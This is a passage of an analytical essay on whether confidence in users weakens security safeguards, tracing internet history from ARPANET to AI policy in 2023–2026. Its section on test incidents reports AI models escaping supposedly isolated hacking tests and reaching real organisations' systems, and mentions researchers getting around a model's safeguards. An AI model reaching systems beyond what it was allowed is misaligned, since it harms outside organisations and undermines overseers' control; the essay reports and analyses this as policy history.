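They also planned how to keep messages private. Clark recalled that they decided early to use end-to-end encryption, in which the sender scrambles a message and only the recipient can unscramble it. They left protecting the network itself for later.

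### How far they trusted the users

The designers' later statements show confidence in the people using the network. *A Flaw In The Design* (Timberg, 2015) quotes Clark as saying they knew untrustworthy people existed but "thought we could exclude them". Vinton Cerf, who designed the internet's basic communication rules, TCP/IP, with Robert Kahn in the 1970s, remembered the early users as "a bunch of geeks who didn't have any intention of destroying the network".

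Clark's remark expresses confidence in the network's members and confidence that everyone else could be kept out. The safeguard against outsiders was weak, because anyone who borrowed a friend's user name and password could usually log on. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973) warned that many people chose easily guessed passwords, such as their initials. He also reported that people had recently crashed at least two major computers under suspicious circumstances, and that two high school students in Los Angeles had compromised an important password on a third.

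The designers therefore had evidence of the danger little more than four years after the first connection. But the historian Janet Abbate told Timberg that the network held hardly anything worth stealing or spying on: "They thought they were building a classroom, and it turned into a bank." In Gordon and Loeb's model, such a small potential loss would justify little spending on security. Choosing better passwords would have taken almost no money or effort, so the careless sites look more complacent than the designers.

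Cerf also said that the designers had not focused on how someone could deliberately wreck the system, because getting it to work at all was hard enough. He and Clark were speaking decades later, after much criticism of the internet's security, and may have remembered their reasons selectively.

### Cost, speed and secrecy

Cerf and Kahn tried to build encryption into TCP/IP but gave up in the late 1970s. Encrypting every message would have required a lot of computing power and probably expensive new hardware, and nobody had a clear way to distribute the keys safely. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, also had serious reservations about encryption on public networks, though it supported secure networks for the military.

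Cerf has emphasised different reasons at different times for the early internet's lack of built-in security. In an interview quoted in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, he said he had wanted to get the system built and tested, and that security could be added afterwards. Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start* summarises another account, in which Cerf had access to advanced cryptography through a classified NSA project but could not share it with colleagues. Both accounts can be true, since secrecy would have made encryption slower to add.

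Reed (2002), who took part in the early design work, blames the NSA more directly in *Security Czar Points Finger of Blame*. Reed writes that the agency blocked a complete encryption design from MIT in 1976–77, and reports second-hand that it warned DARPA against building security into TCP/IP.

Some people opposed a safeguard on principle. Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) describes a proposal to make the network identify its users. Denning recalled that most people in the room opposed this "caller ID" because they thought users had a right to be anonymous. Someone can hold that view without trusting other users, for example because they fear government surveillance.

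The armed forces, which expected enemies, got more protection. The contractor BBN developed an encryption device for ARPANET around 1973, according to *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017). The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that an encryption system was working by 1976. In 1983, the military moved its computers to a separate network because it considered ARPANET's growth a security risk. This fits the claim that people do more to secure a technology when they are less confident it will be used well. But the military also had more money and access to classified cryptography, so its lower confidence may not have been the main reason for the extra protection.

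Leaving encryption out may have been the right decision. The cryptographer Matthew Green told Timberg that the internet would not have succeeded as it did if the designers had required encryption from the start. But the computer scientist Peter Neumann held that nobody can add security to a system designed without it. Later events fully supported neither Neumann's view nor Cerf's, since engineers did add encryption to the civilian internet, but it took decades to spread.

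### What the Morris worm changed

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989). University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but GAO found that a few changes to the program could have made it much more destructive.

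Morris belonged to the community that the designers had trusted, so keeping outsiders away would not have stopped him. According to Timberg, he did not mean to crash the internet. Even if the designers were right about their colleagues' intentions, they still needed protection from a careless experiment.

The worm led to better-organised security work. That same month, DARPA had Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate responses to attacks (Denny, 2026, *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*). Around October 1989, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, created a security group. Its first director, Steve Crocker, recalled suggesting that every standard include a section on security.

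Many authors treated that section as a formality. Brian Carpenter, who worked at the European physics laboratory CERN, wrote in the same exchange, which Denny reproduces, that most of these sections were very weak for many years. From 1992, authors could fill them with the stock sentence "Security issues are not discussed in this memo."

The internet kept its basic design, in which the network delivered whatever users sent and each computer needed its own defenses. GAO told Congress in July 1989 that the internet had no central point of responsibility for security, many sites had weak security, and software problems were hard to resolve. Morris had used a kind of programming error that researchers had identified in the 1960s, and hackers were still exploiting such errors in 2015.

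Confidence in users cannot explain why the internet's security problems lasted so long after 1988. Clark writes in *A social embedding of network security* that the designers had known about them for at least 20 years. In *What Would a More Secure Future Look Like?*, Clark (2008) adds that attacks were almost playful at first but had since become the business of organised crime and cyber-warfare.

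### Self-regulation in the 1990s

By the mid-1990s the internet was open to the public and to business, and American politicians had to decide how much to regulate it. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy tried to remove offensive posts. A service that removed nothing would have been safer from lawsuits.

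Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law says online services are not the publishers of what their users post, and it protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. Congress expected services to police themselves once doing so no longer exposed them to lawsuits. It also wrote into the law that the internet had flourished with "a minimum of government regulation".

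In July 1997, the Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* applied similar reasoning to online business. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead, and it urged governments to encourage industry to regulate itself wherever possible. The administration preferred private efforts to protect privacy but said it would reconsider if they failed.

These documents are better evidence than the designers' recollections because officials gave their reasons at the time. The officials expected companies to behave well enough that few new rules were necessary, which is close to the general claim that people are less willing to regulate a technology when they trust it will be used well. But they also feared that conflicting national and state laws would hold back a growing industry, and they thought companies had commercial reasons to earn customers' trust. They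 were relying partly on markets, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had relied on the price of uranium.

Warnings did not change the policy quickly. In 1998, the hacker group L0pht told a Senate committee how insecure the internet was, and Senator Fred Thompson replied that "we're going to have to do something about it". The Washington Post's *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015) calls what followed a missed opportunity.

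Section 230 probably had little to do with insecure software, because it covers what users post, not programming errors. Software companies protected themselves mainly through licence terms, in which customers agreed that the company would not pay for most losses.

### Why companies sold insecure software

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that insecurity persists largely because the people who could prevent it do not bear the losses. He gave the example of cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security than American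 banks did.

Anderson also explained why software companies release products before making them secure. Customers tend to choose the program that most other people use, so the first company to attract many users may keep the market for years. A competitor that spends another year on security may arrive too late. Customers also will not pay more for security they cannot see.

A manager who estimates every risk correctly, without optimism, may still release a flawed program because other people bear most of the loss. The well-informed company in the extended Gordon–Loeb model spent too little on security for the same reason.

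Companies do respond when poor security does more harm to their business. After several damaging worms in 2001, Microsoft's customers complained, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft then paused much of its work on Windows while programmers looked for flaws. Its managers may also have come to see attacks as more likely, so a change in confidence could have contributed to the response.

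### When distrust weakened encryption

The Clinton administration trusted companies to regulate themselves, but American officials feared that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would use encryption to hide their messages. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the NSA sought control over private communications security from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, before a long dispute over encryption exports.

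The government tried to control encryption in two main ways. One was key escrow, in which officials could obtain a copy of the key to an encrypted message. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the NSA Stopped Trying to Prevent the Spread of Encryption* recounts how technology companies resisted an attempt to put a device called the Clipper chip into electronic products for this purpose. The other was to treat strong encryption as a military technology and restrict its export.

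For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer testing a billion a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key, the length Americans could use within the United States, would take more than 10 billion trillion years. The rules also limited the longer keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key.

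Companies therefore built weak encryption into products for foreign customers, and many programs supported both weak and strong encryption so that they could communicate with everyone. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, but the weak options stayed in widely used software.

In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone able to interfere with a connection could trick certain browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption, and then break it. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted still accepted the weak keys, including the NSA's site. In May, researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack that exploited a different export-grade option. Companies updated their software to refuse the weak keys.

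The export rules arose from distrust and left people less secure, including Americans whom the government had never meant to expose. Officials with more confidence in encryption's users would have had less reason to weaken it. The general claim therefore holds only for rules that require protection, because other rules can forbid protection.

Distrust was only one cause of the later danger. Software companies had 15 years to remove the weak options and often did not, perhaps because some old equipment still needed them or because nobody checked. The researchers showed that the attacks were possible, but not that criminals had used them widely. The controls may also have helped American intelligence agencies read foreign messages in the 1990s, a benefit that outsiders cannot easily measure.

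The same dispute continued after the export limits ended. In eWeek's *Internet Pioneer Vint Cerf Calls for Rapid Web Security Enhancements*, Cerf warned that if the FBI forced companies to build secret ways around encryption for the police, criminals would find and exploit them too. He accepted that the police sometimes have a legitimate need for information, so he did not object to the government's distrust of criminals.

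### Software security rules in 2025 and 2026

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, sets security requirements for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. From 11 September 2026, they must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Most other duties apply from December 2027, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

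The act's stated reasons resemble Anderson's. According to its opening text, many products have widespread flaws and inconsistent updates, and users lack the information to choose secure ones. Lawmakers could reach that conclusion without believing that software companies were malicious.

A separate EU directive on product liability goes further in making companies bear losses. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation if a defect injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. Missing security updates can count as a defect. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and companies cannot use licence terms to avoid liability. It does not cover purely financial losses, which are often the main result of a cyberattack.

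The United States moved the other way. In January 2025, President Joe Biden ordered stricter proof that companies selling software to the government had developed it securely. President Donald Trump removed those requirements in June 2025, and in January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect an older, simpler declaration from their suppliers. The administration objected that the rules were burdensome and put paperwork ahead of real security. This objection concerns the burden and design of a safeguard, so someone who expects constant attacks could make it too.

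## How AI safeguards changed from 2023 to 2026

In 2025, the Trump administration dropped existing rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026, it took more control over them. During the same period, it was also removing security rules for the software it bought, and AI companies were changing their own safeguards.

If confidence weakens safeguards, confident statements should come before safeguards get weaker, and worried ones before they get stronger. Competition could also explain a weaker safeguard, and an incident could explain a stronger one. The main changes came in this order:

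| What came first | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|
| AI researchers and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction (May 2023) | Seven companies made safety promises to the White House (July 2023) |
| Donald Trump campaigned against President Joe Biden's order on AI (2024) | Trump revoked the order (January 2025) |
| Rival companies kept advancing and federal politics turned against regulation (2025) | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause (February 2026) |
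| Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking ability (April 2026) | The US government planned a testing framework and restricted two models (June 2026) |
| Companies disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests (from July 2026) | Companies signed a White House accord and gave outside evaluators more access (September to November 2026) |

Too many events overlapped between 2023 and 2026 to isolate one cause of the changes in AI safeguards. In 2026, for example, more powerful models, serious incidents and public warnings arrived within months of one another. The dates and the reasons people gave can make some explanations less likely, but a confident government or company might have acted the same way for reasons other than its confidence.

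### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and two other companies made voluntary commitments meant to ensure their AI products were safe before release, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists promises to test models internally and externally, invest in cybersecurity, guard against insider threats and share information about risks. In October, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

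Britain then hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. In these cases, voluntary safeguards followed worry about AI.

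The mood had changed by February 2025, when Paris hosted the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, much as Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission had warned about nuclear power in 1955. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

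### The American reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He had campaigned on repealing it because it "hinders AI Innovation", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In May 2025, his administration also rescinded a rule that would have created an export-control category covering model weights, according to the Harvard Law Review. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and someone with a copy can run the model. That December, Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes as a forerunner of his 2026 policy.

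Officials mostly justified the reversal by citing economic benefits and American leadership. They were optimistic, but they said little about whether the people and companies with powerful AI would use it well. Competition with China explains the reversal at least as well as confidence that AI would be used well.

The government loosened its rules in 2025 even though recorded AI incidents rose by more than half that year, so incidents do not explain the change. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford's count of documented incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Some of that rise probably came from wider use of AI and better reporting.

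### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a plan for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

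On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell whether a model had reached a given level, that the political climate had become hostile to regulation, and that the strictest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. In 2023, it had hoped that governments would see the dangers and help by the time those safeguards became necessary.

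Anthropic said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from biological weapons was low, though it could not show that the risk was high either. By contrast, a company that dropped a safeguard out of confidence would probably have said the danger had turned out to be small.

Competition explains Anthropic's eased safety restrictions better than confidence in good use does. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it paused and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and everyone would be less safe. This argument still relies on one kind of confidence in good use, because it assumes Anthropic would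 handle the technology better than its rivals. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in believing this, since it would lose customers if it paused.

Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because the declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict rule can therefore encourage a company to understate a risk if the company measures that risk itself.

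The practical change was smaller than it may sound. The previous policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without similar ones, and Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, though the goals are not binding and Anthropic mostly judges its own progress. The biggest loss was in future safeguards. The previous policy required Anthropic to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by hostile states, but the new policy makes this a recommendation for the whole industry.

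### Mythos and government testing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own systems. Anthropic adopted this safeguard because it did not trust the general public to use the model well, and it acted before anyone was known to have used the model in an attack. The company was under commercial pressure to sell the model widely, although the restricted release also brought it a lot of attention.

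*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that, despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of its limited release.

The government then took more interest in testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had let it test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. On 5 May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to do the same. The White House was also preparing an executive order. It abruptly postponed a draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), and Trump signed a nearly identical final version on 2 June.

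The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. The government could have a model for up to 30 days before the company shared it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and rules out any mandatory licence.

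Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department acted after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

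Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July after promising to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it broadly.

The general claim predicts only part of this. Officials restricted the models when they lost confidence in Anthropic's safeguards, and they singled out foreign users, whom they trusted least. But the same officials remained strongly optimistic about AI's benefits and opposed to regulating it, even as they imposed a severe restriction in response to a specific threat.

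Political conflict may also have contributed. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. The Center for American Progress, which is critical of Trump, thinks the restrictions may have been legitimate but warns that the government could use its new power to punish opponents.

The earlier deregulation may have made the restriction clumsier. The rule rescinded in 2025 would have given the Commerce Department a category for controlling weights. Without it, the department had to rely on powers that, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, fit the case poorly.

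Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. Such uncertainty can make companies want formal rules. PYMNTS reported in *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) that by late June, some people in an industry that had welcomed Trump's hands-off approach already wanted Biden-style regulation.

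### Tests that were not isolated

AI companies test hacking ability by asking models to break into practice systems, which should have no connection to the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test environment. In response, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (Anthropic, July 2026).

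In a September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed until August. The same outside company had built all four tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the test environments were set up incorrectly and gave them access. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also found fault with the models' conduct, which could harm outsiders only because the isolation failed.

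Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but it usually checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

A simple calculation shows why one layer was too few. Suppose isolation fails in one run out of 10,000. Over 141,000 runs, that would mean about 14 failures. If a separate monitor caught 99% of them, the expected number of uncaught failures would fall to about 0.14. In practice, failures come in clusters because one wrong setting can affect many runs at once, but a second layer still helps if it doesn't depend on the same setting.

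These incidents come closer to complacency than most of the policy decisions do. They can be judged against Anthropic's new procedures, under which testers should verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor runs in real time. Anthropic had also seen milder reckless behaviour in its models before. However, it wrote the procedures after the incidents, and its staff did not know that the internet was accessible. They were too confident in the isolation, but they may have failed to check it because they were careless or too busy.

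The companies' response suggests that ignorance was part of the problem. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Only months earlier, it had dropped its general commitment to pause. OpenAI also halted training and testing of its most advanced models in September, after another model escaped from a test environment, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. Incidents explain these pauses much better than a gradual change in confidence does.

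### Trump and self-policing

The incidents also changed the discussion in Washington. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that officials met AI companies privately on 4 August to discuss the testing framework. But on 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four parts:

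- controls on what models can do during training and use, including controls to prevent unintended hacking;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board to make sure problems get fixed.

Trump told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves, and said of their models, "I believe they're going to be used for the good." He said the companies would also be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

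This is one of the clearest statements of confidence that AI will be used well by someone with the power to regulate it. Trump made it while endorsing self-policing over new regulation, which fits the claim that such confidence makes people less willing to regulate. But in the same appearance he said that the United States could not afford to slow down when China and other countries were competing with it, so competition could have led him to the same policy.

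He also endorsed new safeguards despite his confidence. That confidence may have had more effect on who would be in charge of them, as trust in technology companies did in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

The accord may have added less than the list suggests. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press story, notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. It also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks. The signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company could break it without a legal penalty.

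Reuters reported in early November that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His administration had restricted Anthropic's models five months before he spoke favourably of guardrails, so the change in what he said cannot have caused that restriction, though he may have been more worried in June than he said publicly.

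### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies had promised outside testing since 2023, but the testers often had access to little more than the model itself. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that even the best outside assessments lacked features standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

After the test incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR could see a wide range of records, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks.

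Anthropic went further on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

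METR and the others have access only because the companies agreed to it, unlike the government inspectors at American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island.

The evaluators arrived within months of the disclosures, which fits the explanation that incidents led to stronger safeguards. Competition may also have helped. OpenAI announced its agreements a month after Anthropic did, and a company may not want to look less open than its closest rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that rigorous audits will make investors and customers more confident, which would give companies a commercial reason to accept them. Competition can therefore strengthen safeguards that customers and investors can see.

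### How well companies protect model weights

Outsiders have more trouble seeing how well a company protects its models' weights. A thief who copied them would get a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, and could run it without the developer's safeguards, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains.

In May 2024, the research organisation RAND recommended several ways to protect model weights, such as keeping copies on only a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It judged that companies could adopt them all within a year but that none was widely used (RAND (2024)). RAND also defined five levels of security, ranging from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which would protect against the most capable states and which nobody yet knows how to achieve. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) listed 262 measures for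 reaching level 3, which protects against organised criminals and insiders. RAND estimated that a company could implement them in six to 12 months.

The newest assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that cited two people familiar with the matter and was covered in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that neither fully met level 3 and that their security was well below what they would need against China, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

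Cost and competition are more likely reasons for this gap at Anthropic than overconfidence. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state-backed hackers, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Rosen said better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting what employees can see, both of which could slow development.

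Another likely reason is the externality in Gordon and Loeb's extended model, since a developer would not bear all the harm if a thief used its AI to attack hospitals or banks. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". They also need the government's help because they lack its classified information about foreign hackers.

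A good security record may still have made some companies less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and noted that some developers had made no public commitments to secure theirs. But the absence of known thefts offers limited reassurance, because copying weights, unlike stealing uranium, leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed.

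Anthropic put more effort into security in April 2026, before it discovered the test incidents. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because a model as capable as Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By early summer, most teams had met the goals required for returning to their normal work.

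Anthropic's account gives no dollar figure, so we cannot compare the spending with the expected loss from a theft. But the number of engineers shows a substantial effort, which followed worry about a more capable model. AI companies' recruitment is another sign of investment. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they were hiring from American intelligence agencies.

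In February of that year, Anthropic stopped committing itself to protection against hostile states, but in April it began a company-wide effort to improve security. Someone who looked only at its policy would have concluded that its security was getting weaker.

### Developers who worry and still build

Low confidence that AI will be used well has not been enough to make the most worried developers stop. Anthropic acknowledged in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial reprinted in The Korea Times. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the White House in September that AI had "very real risks". The company continued to release more capable models throughout 2026.

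Anthropic may be in a similar position to the states in Stafford and colleagues' model, which take known risks because they fear losing to a rival. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone unless regulators act. In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to control its pace. Anthropic's worry seems to have increased its support for industry-wide rules more than its willingness to stop alone.

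In September, however, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety requirements, even though its rivals had not promised to wait.

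## Arguments over whether optimism erodes AI safeguards

President Trump and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed the same voluntary accord in September 2026, although Trump sounded much more confident that AI would be used well. Writers on AI disagree about how much such beliefs matter. Some blame optimism for weak safeguards, others blame fear, and a third group thinks companies and governments resist rules mostly because of competition and self-interest.

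### The cost of delay

Optimism could erode safeguards by making every delay look expensive. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, took this reasoning about as far as it can go. Andreessen co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will prevent many deaths, including deaths from pandemics and car crashes.
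2. Slowing AI delays these benefits, so people die who could have lived.
3. Slowing AI therefore costs lives, and Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder".

The manifesto's argument about delay counts against a rule only if the rule slows AI down and prevents fewer deaths than the delay causes. Suppose AI medicine will save a million lives a year, and a testing rule delays it by six months. The delay causes 500,000 deaths. If the tests would remove a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people, they save a million lives on average, and the rule is justified. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would expect the tests to save only 100,000 lives and would reject the rule. The decision therefore depends on the estimated risk as well as the benefits, and the manifesto's argument omits the risk.

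Andreessen is confident in market incentives, much as the Atomic Energy Commission relied on the price of uranium. He does not assume that people will use AI well, and writes that markets do not require people to be "perfect, or even well intentioned", because a seller who disappoints buyers has to improve or leave the market. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. If so, a rule that blocks a good product mostly hurts people other than its maker.

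The best reply is that markets correct only the harms that buyers notice. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, compares two cases. Three of the first commercial jets, the de Havilland Comets, crashed in their first year. Sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. The market had removed a danger to customers, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and it took decades to understand the damage and international treaties to stop it. Andreessen's confidence in markets is reasonable if the worst harms from AI resemble a plane crash, but not if they resemble ozone damage.

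It is also uncertain whether optimism led Andreessen to oppose AI rules. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) describes both a faith in technology and a "libertarian-ish aversion to regulation". A libertarian might oppose them without expecting much from AI, and an investor has financial reasons to do so. Andreessen's opponents need not be pessimists either. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* objects that he is attacking a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in general.

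Vice President JD Vance made a similar case in Paris in February 2025. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that people are often too risk-averse about new technology, and that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI* quotes his warning that a new industrial revolution will never happen "if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary".

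Vance connected optimism with lighter rules. He called for international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it, and in the next sentence asked Europeans to approach AI with optimism. But he also said that not all safety concerns "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) notes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes him saying in the same speech that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. Someone with that worry has good reason to want strong security along with light regulation.

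Vance also argued that restrictions would unfairly help companies already in the market. That objection doesn't depend on optimism, since a pessimist could also worry about a monopoly.

Two parts of the case against optimism can be tested. Researchers could check whether a given rule delays useful products by comparing release dates in places with and without it. They could also test whether optimistic arguments make officials less willing to regulate. Battiston and colleagues got mixed results when they tested optimistic messages on the public. Legislators might react differently, so a better test would give randomly chosen legislators different briefings on AI's benefits and track how they voted.

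### Promises made to win funding

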